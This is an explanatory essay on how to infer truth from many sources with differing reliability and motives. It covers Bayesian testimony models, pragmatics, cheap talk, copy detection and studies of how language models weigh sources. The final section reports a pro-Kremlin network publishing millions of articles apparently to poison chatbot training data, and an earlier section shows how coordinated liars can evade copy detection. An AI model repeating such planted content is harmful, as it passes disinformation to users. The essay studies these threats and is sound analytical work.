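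Many sources also make too few claims to be judged separately. One remedy is to borrow information from similar sources. Pullin and colleagues include a version of Dawid–Skene that treats sources as members of a population, so a source with little data gets an estimate close to the group's. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies a similar idea to systems that look up documents before answering, by setting a prior for each type of source. Its test collection contains 120 health documents, including 10 with misleading claims written to resemble the questions, so ranking by similarity alone would not favor a clinical study over them. *MultiRAG* (2025), another framework for answering questions from several sources, cites both TruthFinder and the Latent Truth Model.

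A network trained on LawZero's records could borrow information in this way too, since each record includes the source, venue and date. Truth-discovery methods usually treat each question separately, but the network could also use connections between questions. For example, measurements of gravity are evidence about a claim by the Flat Earth Society, even if no other source discusses that exact claim. Such connections might make up for a shortage of sources, but the theorems about independent sources don't show how well a network would use them.

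Omissions are harder to interpret in prose. A cast list that leaves out an actor is some evidence that he was not in the film, because such lists aim to be fairly complete, but a newspaper article that doesn't mention the spring is almost no evidence of whether it is dry. The Latent Truth Model accepted every claim when Zhao and colleagues removed the omissions from its data, so a version for text would need explicit denials or a way to recognise when an omission is evidence.

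Reliability also varies by subject. Zhao and colleagues fit their model to one type of fact at a time, because a bookseller may be careful about authors and careless about publishers. Suppose a writer makes 90% of her claims about geography, where she is right 90% of the time, and the rest about medicine, where she is right 30% of the time. Her overall accuracy is 84%. A model that used this figure for a medical claim would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 5.25, when it should multiply them by 0.43. Estimating her reliability separately for each subject would avoid this mistake, but each estimate would be based on less data.

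They would also need the assumption that rules out the mirror solution to hold within each subject. If most people who write about a topic believe the same myth, a method that assumes the average source beats chance will accept the myth and rate the few writers who reject it as less reliable. Evidence from other subjects could correct this only if those few writers are also more reliable on those subjects, which is the same condition that Joshi and colleagues' small models needed.

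## Learning from speakers who have motives

A method like Dawid and Skene's gives each source a fixed set of error rates. People's errors are less regular because they choose what to say. A used-car seller may be truthful about the mileage, which a buyer can check, and misleading about the gearbox, which she can't. He may tell his own mechanic something different. To learn from him, a listener needs some idea of what he believes, what he wants and whom he is addressing.

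### Hume on miracles

In "Of Miracles", part of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be "more miraculous" than the event itself. Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, restates this with Bayes' rule. The report makes the event more likely than not exactly when the product of the prior odds and the likelihood ratio exceeds 1.

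Earman illustrates the argument with a miracle whose prior probability is one in 100 million. A religious believer who saw it would almost certainly report it. The report therefore raises the miracle's probability above one half only if believers report such a miracle on fewer than about one in 100 million occasions when it does not happen. Hume thought that religious zeal and the love of wonder made false reports much more common than that.

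Richard Price, who arranged the publication of Bayes' essay, replied that people rightly believe very improbable reports all the time. A newspaper that names the winning lottery ticket reports an event with tiny prior odds, and readers believe it. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, works through a version in which a clerk passes on the right number 99% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. With 10,000 tickets, the two ways in which the paper could name a given ticket have these probabilities:

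The ticket won: 0.0001 × 0.99 = 0.000099

The ticket lost: 0.9999 × 0.01 × (1/9,999) = 0.000001

The ticket's owner should therefore be 99% sure of having won. On a natural reading, Hume's maxim implies that the owner should reject the report, because a 1% chance of error is larger than a 0.01% chance of winning. Millican corrects the maxim by comparing the probability of the event with the probability of a false report *of that particular event*, which is much lower than the probability of a false report in general.

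A motive can undo this protection by concentrating the errors. Suppose the clerk still gets the number right 99% of the time, but whenever he gets it wrong, he passes on his brother's number. If the paper names the brother's ticket, the probability that it really won is only about 1%. The clerk's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a method that scores sources by accuracy alone would miss the difference. Price conceded something similar when he wrote that improbability weakens testimony mainly through its "tendency to influence the principles of deceit".

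Earman also shows that enough independent witnesses can make a miracle probable, however low its prior probability, as long as it isn't zero. If each witness is ten times as likely to report the miracle when it happened as when it didn't, nine such reports raise a probability of one in 100 million to about 91%. But nobody has good figures for how often people falsely report resurrections, and Bayes' rule can't be used to derive them without other evidence. Two people who both follow the rule can therefore disagree about a miracle because they disagree about how reliable the witnesses are.

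### Updating the claim and the speaker together

A buyer who has just met a seller has to judge the car and the seller's honesty at the same time. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.5 to the car being sound and, independently, 0.5 to the seller being honest. Honest and motivated sellers both always call a sound car sound. An honest seller calls an unsound car sound with probability 0.1, perhaps because he missed the fault, and a motivated seller does so with probability 0.8. This seller says the car is sound.

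| Possibility | Prior | Probability of the claim | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound car, honest seller | 0.25 | 1 | 0.345 |
| Sound car, motivated seller | 0.25 | 1 | 0.345 |
| Unsound car, honest seller | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.034 |
| Unsound car, motivated seller | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.276 |

The buyer gets the last column by multiplying each prior by the probability of the claim and dividing by the total, 0.725. Her belief that the car is sound rises to 0.69, while her belief that the seller is honest falls to 0.38, because a motivated seller was more likely than an honest one to make this claim.

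If a mechanic then finds a defect, only the last two rows remain possible, and the probability that the seller is honest falls to 0.11. If the mechanic finds that the car is sound, the probability returns only to 0.5, because the seller would have praised a sound car whether or not he was honest. If the seller had instead said that the car was unsound, the buyer would have put the probability that he was honest at 0.82.

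The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a general model of this kind in 2003. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare it with later alternatives. In the basic version, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one says "yes" with probability *a* whatever the truth is. If *h* is the prior probability of the claim and *r* is the prior probability that the source is reliable, a report of "yes" gives

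*P*(claim is true) = *h*(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

*P*(source is reliable) = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

The second formula implies that trust falls whenever the claim is less probable than a "yes" from an unreliable source (*h* < *a*). With *h* = 0.3 and *r* = *a* = 0.5, one report raises belief in the claim to 0.56 and lowers trust in the source to 0.38. If a second independent source agrees, belief rises to 0.79 and trust in the first source recovers to 0.53. A third raises them to 0.92 and 0.61.

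Agreement on an unlikely story can be especially convincing. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of a book by Bovens and Hartmann, discusses this as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose three independent witnesses each have a 50% chance of being reliable, and unreliable witnesses answer at random. If all three say "yes" to a claim, its probability rises from 50% to 96%. If they all name the same one of 100 equally likely suspects, the probability that he is guilty rises from 1% to 99.99%. As in the lottery, random errors would rarely land on the same answer. A shared grudge against that suspect would make the agreement much less convincing.

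People seem to update in roughly this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, asked 100 people how likely the UK stock market was to crash within six months and how reliable economists were. The average answers were 32% and 60%. Participants then read that an economist was completely certain of a crash. They came to think a crash more likely and the economist less reliable, but when two more economists agreed, trust in the first recovered. The evidence for the initial fall in trust was strong, with the data about 10,900 times more probable if trust had changed than if it had not. In a second scenario, biologists predicted growth in Norway's salmon population, which participants already thought 81% likely, and trust rose only slightly. A second experiment with 100 new participants found both patterns again. Madsen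 and colleagues tested the direction of these changes, not whether people matched the formulas' exact numbers.

### Speakers who choose between true statements

Motives also affect which true things people say. The rational speech act (RSA) framework, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, models a listener who reasons about why a speaker chose these words over others. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out its three equations, where *s* is a state of the world and *u* is an utterance:

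Literal listener: *L*₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) · *T*(*u*, *s*)

Speaker: *S*₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(α(log *L*₀(*s* | *u*) − *C*(*u*)))

Pragmatic listener: *L*₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*s*) · *S*₁(*u* | *s*)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", with the results scaled to add up to 1. *T* is 1 if the utterance is true in that state and 0 if false, *C* is the effort of saying it, and α measures how consistently the speaker picks the most useful words. The literal listener only rules out states where the utterance is false. The speaker prefers words that would lead this listener to the right state, and the pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice.

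In Frank and Goodman's example, a speaker uses one word to pick out one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. Here α is 1 and every word takes the same effort. A literal listener who hears "blue" gives each blue object a probability of 0.5. If the speaker means the blue circle, "circle" is more useful than "blue" because it identifies the object for certain, so she says "circle" with probability 2/3 and "blue" with probability 1/3. If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally useful, so she says each with probability 1/2. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" therefore compares 1/2 with 1/3, and gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4.

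The same reasoning explains why "some students passed" suggests that not all of them did. Schwarz also models this case in *RSA models of scalar implicature*. If everyone passed, a helpful speaker says "some" only a third of the time, because "all" is more informative. If the two possibilities were equally likely at first, hearing "some" raises the probability that someone failed from 0.5 to 0.75.

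That inference depends on what the speaker knows. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, extended the model to speakers who have seen only part of the evidence. Such a speaker scores each utterance by averaging over the states that she thinks possible:

*U*(*u*) = Σₛ *B*(*s*) log *L*₀(*s* | *u*) − *C*(*u*)

*B* stands for the speaker's own probabilities. If she has marked two of three students' exams and both passed, she can't rule out that the third failed. "All" then scores minus infinity, because the sum includes log 0, so she says "some" even if the third student passed too. Goodman and Stuhlmüller told participants how many of three objects a speaker had examined, and asked them to divide $100 in bets among the possible totals. Participants took "some" to mean "not all" when the speaker had examined all three, but this inference weakened when she had examined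 fewer.

The result changes again when speakers have a different aim. Suppose a head teacher wants to impress parents and a rival wants to put them off. Both know the exam results, and neither ever says anything false.

| Speaker | Chance of saying "some" if all passed | Probability that someone failed, after "some" |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| Head teacher | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0.5 |

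All three speakers say only true things, but the same sentence is enough to answer the question in one case and provides no evidence about it in another.

The standard RSA speaker cannot lie, because a false utterance would lead the literal listener to rule out the true state. To model a liar, a researcher has to change the speaker's goal. In the extreme case, the car seller cares only about making the sale, so his choice of words doesn't depend on the car's condition and the buyer learns nothing from them, as with the water seller near the spring. The equations also assume that the listener knows what the words mean, and her task is harder if she must infer that too.

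### What diverging interests keep hidden

Most speakers are neither perfectly helpful nor indifferent to the truth. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled speakers between these extremes. Their model is the standard one for cheap talk, meaning messages that the speaker loses nothing by sending and that the listener cannot check.

Suppose a car's condition is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The seller knows the number, and the buyer pays according to her best estimate of it. The seller wants that estimate to be 0.1 higher than the truth. If the buyer believed every number he gave, he would add 0.1. If she learned to subtract 0.1, he would add more, so no exact figure stays believable.

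Sellers can still convey a rough grade. Suppose they say "poor" when the condition is below 0.3 and "good" when it is above. The buyer's best estimate is then 0.15 for a "poor" car and 0.65 for a "good" one. A seller whose car is at exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so he has no preference between the two words. Sellers with worse cars do better with "poor" and sellers with better cars do better with "good", so nobody gains by switching. No stable arrangement can convey more than two grades here. If the seller wanted to exaggerate by only 0.02, five grades would be possible. If he wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the buyer would learn nothing from his words.

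The buyer in this model is already perfectly rational and knows exactly how biased the seller is, so better reasoning would not help her. A world model trained on a million such advertisements would face the same limit, because sellers use the same word for cars at 0.35 and 0.95 and never write down the difference. The world model would need other evidence, such as inspection records or messages that the same sellers sent to their mechanics, whom they had no reason to mislead. LawZero's records of source and venue would help to tell these audiences apart. The theory also assumes that sellers don't mind lying and face no consequences for it later, so people who value honesty or their reputation may reveal more.

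### Language models as listeners

To infer truth from what people say, a trained network has to reason about speakers roughly as these theories describe. Two studies from late 2026 tested whether language models do this.

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something implies that you believe it. The researchers wrote 200 such sentences and gave them to eleven open-weight models and Claude Haiku 5.5. Overall, the models judged these sentences more sensible than contradictions and less sensible than ordinary statements, as people do. When the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and so not vouching for it, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points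 for models that reasoned before answering and by 40 for models that did not. The same change raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

The models therefore responded to what the speaker was doing as well as to the words. Zheng and colleagues then used the RSA equations to check how the models reached their judgements. They described 12 situations and asked each model how likely a woman called Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. Separately, they gave the model a sentence and asked which situations Robin might be in. According to the third RSA equation, a listener should consider only the situations in which it would expect the speaker to say the sentence.

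The two sets of answers often disagreed. In one situation, Robin has seen good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but still can't believe it. Most models predicted that she would say it was not safe, rather than "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that". Yet when given that sentence, they accepted this situation as a likely explanation. Depending on the model family, models made this error in 2% to 34% of the situations where it was possible without reasoning, and in 27% to 58% with reasoning. In the earlier tests, Haiku and the Qwen models had named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, which suggests that they were recalling a known puzzle instead of reasoning about Robin.

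Philosophers often discuss Moore's paradox, so models may rely on recall here more than they would with a car advertisement. Zheng and colleagues also note that larger proprietary models may behave differently. Still, if a model follows Bayes' rule, its speaker and listener cannot contradict each other. LawZero's training objective is supposed to remove such contradictions from the Predictor, so this test would be useful to run on the Predictor.

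In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) studied how six models weigh scientific and spiritual testimony. Five of the six had been out for more than a year when the study appeared in November, so newer models may differ.

The first experiment attributed vague New Age statements either to a physicist or to a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had rated the physicist more credible, at 4.34 against 3.69 on a seven-point scale. Guan had each model answer both as itself and as 301 of the original participants. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and method, the spiritual leader was rated more credible, and the other two were effectively ties. When Guan rewrote the statements in equally empty physics vocabulary, ten combinations favoured the physicist. The models' ratings seem to have depended on whether the words suited the speaker. That isn't clearly worse than favouring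 the physicist, as people did, since a physicist has no special authority on meaningless sentences.

In the second experiment, a trusted expert who shared a belief said that how it worked was "a mystery". People's confidence fell by 0.61 points for religious beliefs and 1.13 for scientific ones. When models played the same people, their confidence barely changed for religious beliefs (between −0.25 and +0.09) but fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points for scientific ones. The models started with about the same confidence as the people they imitated, so matching a person's beliefs did not guarantee matching how that person responds to testimony.

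The third experiment gave the models the speakers' track records. Two residents of an invented village had forecast the river level for 20 weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10. Each then endorsed explanations of local events, for example that a summer fever came from goat pens or from burial-ground spirits. The table shows how many more points out of 100 a claim received when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did.

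| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The models gave spiritual explanations very low starting probabilities, which leaves less room for an endorsement to matter. Even so, if the forecaster's 90% accuracy applied fully to spirits, his endorsement would multiply the odds by nine and raise a claim from 5% to 32%. Sonnet and GPT-5 started near 5% and moved far less, so they must have treated his skill with rivers as nearly irrelevant to spirits. Guan also had the models answer as lifelong residents of a village where spirits exist, which raised the starting probabilities to between 26% and 63%. Four models still relied on the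 forecaster's record more for natural causes than for spiritual ones, but this difference disappeared in Qwen. Llama made little use of the record for either kind of cause.

Applying a track record only to related subjects is reasonable, and a method that estimates reliability by subject would do the same. Nobody can check whether the models chose the right subjects, because the village is invented and the questions about it have no true answers. When the forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, every model gave his record less weight on questions about natural causes, by roughly 5 to 18 points, although his forecasts were just as accurate.

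### When the listener has the speaker wrong

The car buyer's conclusion depends on her initial guess about how honest sellers are, and she cannot tell from the seller's statement whether that guess is right. The same claim would have raised her belief that the car is sound to 0.85 if she had started with a 0.9 probability of honesty, but only to 0.58 if she had started with 0.1. If every seller calls every car sound, half of the cars they recommend are unsound, so even her estimate of 0.69 is too high.

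Hearing more statements from a liar can make a listener's error worse. Merdes and colleagues examine a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson in which a source's accuracy can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so the listener can in principle recognise a consistent liar. Suppose she gives a false claim even odds and expects the source to be right two times in three. If the source is a liar who asserts the claim three times, Olsson's equations put her belief in it at 0.67, then 0.80, then 0.90. Her trust in him also rises, from 0.67 to 0.75, because his later reports agree with what he has already persuaded her to believe.

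Merdes and colleagues ran simulations in which listeners received ten reports from one source, whose true accuracy ranged from 0 to 1. Listeners who revised their trust were barely more accurate than listeners who kept it fixed at 0.66, and both did poorly with consistent liars. Telling listeners in Olsson's model beforehand how often such claims are true helped them recognise some liars, but large errors remained. A listener who began with no view about the source's accuracy would learn nothing from its reports.

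Some of this trouble comes from remembering only the two overall probabilities, 0.69 and 0.38. This shortcut ignores how the buyer's beliefs about the car and the seller depend on each other after his first claim. If the car is unsound, he is probably motivated. Suppose he makes the claim again. If he chooses afresh what to say each time, the correct probability that the car is sound is 0.75, but the shortcut gives 0.81. If he is just repeating himself, the probability should stay at 0.69. The buyer can avoid this mistake by remembering every report and recalculating from the start, though her answer still depends on her original guess about his honesty.

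A source can also shape the listener's view of other sources. *Interpretive Blindness* (2021) models learners who judge testimony partly by whether a source promotes or challenges it. After repeated Bayesian updating, such a learner can end up with only those views of the sources that support the limited evidence it already accepts. A newsletter that praises its own reporting and dismisses every rival could have this effect on a loyal reader.

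Checking claims against known outcomes is the most direct remedy. Finding one defect in a car that the seller called sound multiplies by eight the odds that he is motivated, and a second such car would lower the probability that he is honest from 0.11 to about 0.015. But sellers know which claims buyers can check. If they tell the truth about mileage because buyers can check it, a perfect record on mileage is poor evidence that they are honest about gearboxes. A system that learns whom to trust from verifiable facts could therefore overestimate people's honesty about things it cannot verify.

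## When many sources share an error or coordinate a falsehood

Suppose a signpost on the mountain path points to the wrong spring. Twenty honest walkers follow it, find an empty basin and report that the spring is dry. They didn't copy each other, but their twenty reports provide little more evidence than one would. This is a shared error, a mistake that several sources make for a common reason. A popular myth, a copied article or a paid campaign can have the same effect.

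Methods such as Dawid and Skene's treat agreement between sources as a sign of reliability. When many sources share an error, these methods count each one as a vote for the false claim and also raise their estimates of those sources' accuracy.

### How many independent sources a crowd is worth

Suppose *n* people each estimate the spring's flow. Their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The average of their estimates then has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

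*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between their errors is 0.2, 100 sources count as 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent sources. Adding 900 more raises the figure only to 4.98, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5. Five people who measured the flow independently would therefore do slightly better than a thousand whose errors are this correlated.

The formula describes averages, and very different situations can produce the same correlation. People might share many small influences all the time, or they might usually work independently and occasionally all copy one source. In the second case, how much they agree is a clue to whether they worked independently or copied.

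### When unanimity weakens the evidence

Take sources that are each right 60% of the time about a yes-or-no claim. There is a 90% chance that they err independently and a 10% chance that they all copy one origin, which is also right 60% of the time. If all *n* of them say that the claim is true, the likelihood ratio is

(0.9 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.4ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.4)

| Sources, all agreeing | Ratio if surely independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of copying | Probability that they copied |
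|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10% |
| 4 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 42% |
| 10 | 58 | 1.6 | 95% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 1.5 | over 99.9% |

The last column assumes even prior odds. Agreement among four sources is stronger evidence for the claim than a single source's report, but agreement among all twenty is no stronger than that single report. Twenty independent sources of this quality would all assert a true claim only about once in 27,000 times, so copying is a far better explanation of their agreement.

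If nineteen sources say "true" and one says "false", they can't all have copied the same origin, and the likelihood ratio jumps to about 1,480. This assumes that either all the sources copy or none do. If nineteen could copy while one worked alone, the dissent would be much weaker evidence, and anyone running a campaign could plant a dissenter.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this effect with an invented Roman pot. A laboratory test for whether the pot came from Britain or Italy is wrong 30% of the time. In 1% of pots, the maker added the substance that the test detects, and these contaminated pots test "British" 90% of the time wherever they were made. The probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five "British" results in a row, drops to 62% after twenty, and keeps falling toward 50%. This is worse than in the copying example,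 because testing a contaminated pot gives no information about its origin, while a copied source still gives some. If the test worked even slightly on contaminated pots, the probability would fall and then slowly rise again.

Gunn and colleagues also applied the model to police line-ups, using error rates from experiments with eyewitnesses. If 1% of line-ups are biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. Even if only one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in the Talmud that a court must acquit a defendant whom every judge finds guilty. The link is loose, because the passage they quote bases the rule on the need to wait a day for new arguments in the defendant's favour.

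### Language models make the same mistakes

Different language models often give the same wrong answer, although people who put one question to several models usually hope that their errors will be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the one with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the other, which had 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

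Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or used the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for these factors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

This agreement needn't come from copying, since some wrong options are more plausible than others, but it still makes a vote less reliable. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent, an answer they both gave would be wrong about 2% of the time. If they are both wrong on 10% of questions, and give the same answer on 60% of those, a shared answer is wrong about 8% of the time.

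Shared errors also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers as the answer key, the accuracy of weaker models was overstated because mistakes they shared with the strong model counted as correct. The models in the study are now old, but the link between accuracy and shared error gives little reason to expect that newer models err more independently.

### Finding copiers by their mistakes

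Falsehoods often spread when websites copy one another. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of United Airlines' "second bankruptcy". Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, propose a way to detect copying without knowing where any site got its information.

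Their idea is that shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared truths. Two careful people will both write that Paris is the capital of France, but they are unlikely to make the same unusual error. In the basic model, every question has one right answer and *n* equally likely wrong ones, an independent source errs with probability ε, and a copier copies each item with probability *c*. The table gives the probability of each outcome for two sources. The last column uses the settings from their main test on real data (ε = 0.2, *c* = 0.8, *n* = 100).

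| The two sources give | If independent | If one copies | Odds of copying change by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | (1 − ε)² | *c*(1 − ε) + (1 − *c*)(1 − ε)² | × 1.2 |
| The same false answer | ε²/*n* | *c*ε + (1 − *c*)ε²/*n* | × 400 |
| Different answers | the remainder, *d* | (1 − *c*)*d* | × 0.2 |

If the chance of copying starts at 20%, ten shared truths raise it to 61%, while a single shared mistake raises it to 99%.

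Using this rule requires knowing which answers are false, but judging that requires knowing which sources copied, so the program alternates between estimating one and estimating the other. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is right about all five. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 made a mistake in copying.

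| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIT | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | UC Irvine | Google |
| 2 | Berkeley | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | AT&T | Google |
| 3 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| 4 | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |
| 5 | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington |

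A majority vote gives the wrong employer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. The program initially assigns a high probability of copying to sources 1 and 2 as well, 0.87, because they agree on three answers. That probability drops to 0.18 once the program has provisionally estimated which answers are true, because all the answers these two share are among them. The probability stays above 0.95 between sources 3, 4 and 5, so their votes together now count for little more than one. This corrects the employers of Dewitt and Halevy. To correct Carey's, the program must also estimate each source's accuracy, which gives source 1 more weight.

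Majority voting on real listings from 877 online bookshops found the right list of authors 71% of the time, when checked against the covers of 100 books. Estimating the shops' accuracy raised this to 79%, detecting copying instead raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Treating similar author lists as partial support for each other added two more percentage points. Popularity was a poor guide to quality, since voting among only the ten most-copied shops gave the right list just 58% of the time.

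In simulations where most sources were copiers, methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a plain vote. The copiers agreed with one another, so the methods rated them as reliable and gave their shared mistakes extra weight.

Copy detection depends on there being many possible wrong answers. A shared mistake would multiply the odds of copying by about 400 if there were 100 possible wrong answers, but only by about 8 if there were two. A popular myth is even harder to handle, because thousands of people can believe it without having copied any particular source. Dong and colleagues describe extensions that treat a common false answer as weaker evidence of copying, which prevents false accusations of copying but doesn't correct the myth.

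### The surprisingly popular answer

Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but most people in one survey said Philadelphia was, probably because it is a large and famous city in that state. Everybody knows that Philadelphia is famous, so a vote counts that one piece of information again for each voter, while only a minority know that Harrisburg is the capital.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, suggest asking people for their own answer and the percentage of others who will agree with it, then picking the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When people were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, those who thought it was expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who knew the capital is Harrisburg expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore high, and fewer people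 answered "yes" than predicted, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

The rule can succeed where votes and stated confidence can't. Prelec and colleagues prove this with an idealised version of two questions, in which people reason perfectly from what they know:

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Voted yes | 67% | 67% |
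| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are the same for both questions, so no method that uses only votes and confidence could get both right. This is an identifiability problem, and the predictions solve it by adding a new kind of data.

Across 490 real questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split and the rule had few chances to overturn the majority. When an artwork was worth $100,000, an average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time.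 They all knew that expensive art is rare, and the vote counted this knowledge once per person. The rule corrected for this by, in effect, lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

The method works only if some people have the right information and answer honestly. In the idealised Philadelphia example, adding 15 fake respondents for every 100 real ones would be enough to restore the wrong answer, if the fake ones voted "yes" and predicted that nobody else would. Prelec and colleagues recommend a scoring system that pays people for honest answers and predictions, but it wouldn't deter someone from lying if they cared more about the outcome than the payment.

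A model that learns from text has no survey of what people predict others will answer, but writers sometimes include such a prediction alongside their own claim, as in "most people think it's Philadelphia, but it's Harrisburg". A network might learn that a minority who can describe the majority's mistake are often right. But conspiracy theorists also write this way, so the network would need other evidence to tell the two groups apart.

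### When liars imitate honest sources

Dong and colleagues tested how many liars it takes to defeat copy detection. They started with 25 ordinary sources, only five of them independent, and added a group that all gave the same false answer to one question. What the group did on the other questions made an enormous difference:

| Liars' behaviour on other questions | Liars needed |
|---|---|
| All copy one source exactly | More than 1,000 |
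| Copy 80% of answers from a source that is half wrong, and pick the rest at random | About 500 |
| Copy 50% from such a source, and pick the rest at random | 6 |
| Copy 80% from a source that is always right, and pick the rest at random | 4 |

Four liars could falsify one answer by being mostly accurate about everything else, while a thousand obvious copiers failed. With the same strategy, it took more than 700 liars to falsify five answers, because each shared falsehood made the copying easier to spot. When liars copied only half their answers, fewer than 100 of them could falsify 50.

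Members of a careful group could also make different small mistakes, write in different styles, disagree about unimportant things and tell the truth on every subject except one. Their records would then look the same as those of honest people who had independently reached the same view. There are two possible explanations: the claim is true and most writers are honest, or the claim is false and most writers belong to the group. If the records are equally probable under both, the likelihood ratio is 1, and only the reasoner's prior can separate them. Like the mirror solution, this is a failure of identifiability, so neither more text of the same kind nor better software can remove it.

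Imitation is difficult because the group has to keep up thousands of believable sources for years and make its one lie fit everything else that people know. A false claim about what happened in a closed room would contradict very little, but one about a bridge that millions of people cross would contradict many ordinary remarks about traffic.

### Measurements as anchors

A measurement helps because its errors usually have different causes from the sources' errors. Suppose the twenty unanimous sources from the earlier example say that the spring is dry, but a flow gauge that is right 90% of the time shows that it is running. If the prior odds are even, the sources raise the odds of "dry" to 1.5 and the gauge reading divides them by 9, so the probability that the spring is dry falls to 14%.

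A reasoner that wrongly treated the sources as independent would start from odds of 3,325 to 1 that the spring was dry. After the gauge reading, it would still be 99.7% sure. Bringing that below 50% would take four independent gauges, all showing running water. An anchor is therefore of limited use to a system that counts copies as independent sources. Gauges can share faults too, so ten from the same faulty batch don't provide ten independent readings, just as ten tests on a contaminated pot don't.

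Measurements can also expose a group of unreliable sources. If the sources that agree about this spring also all agreed about another spring, and a gauge there proved them wrong, a reasoner should trust all of them less. This check fails if the group lies only where nobody can measure.

### Websites that publish for machines

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported on a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda. The network's sites, about 150 in total, only republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the network put out 3.6 million articles in 2024, and that NewsGuard said popular chatbots repeated the network's stories in 33% of their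 answers. A month before NewsGuard's report, the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, had concluded that the network probably existed to influence language models more than human readers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) found a much smaller effect. Its researchers put 13 questions about known Russian falsehoods to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland, and repeated them to get 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the falsehood and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a caution. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to label it as disinformation.

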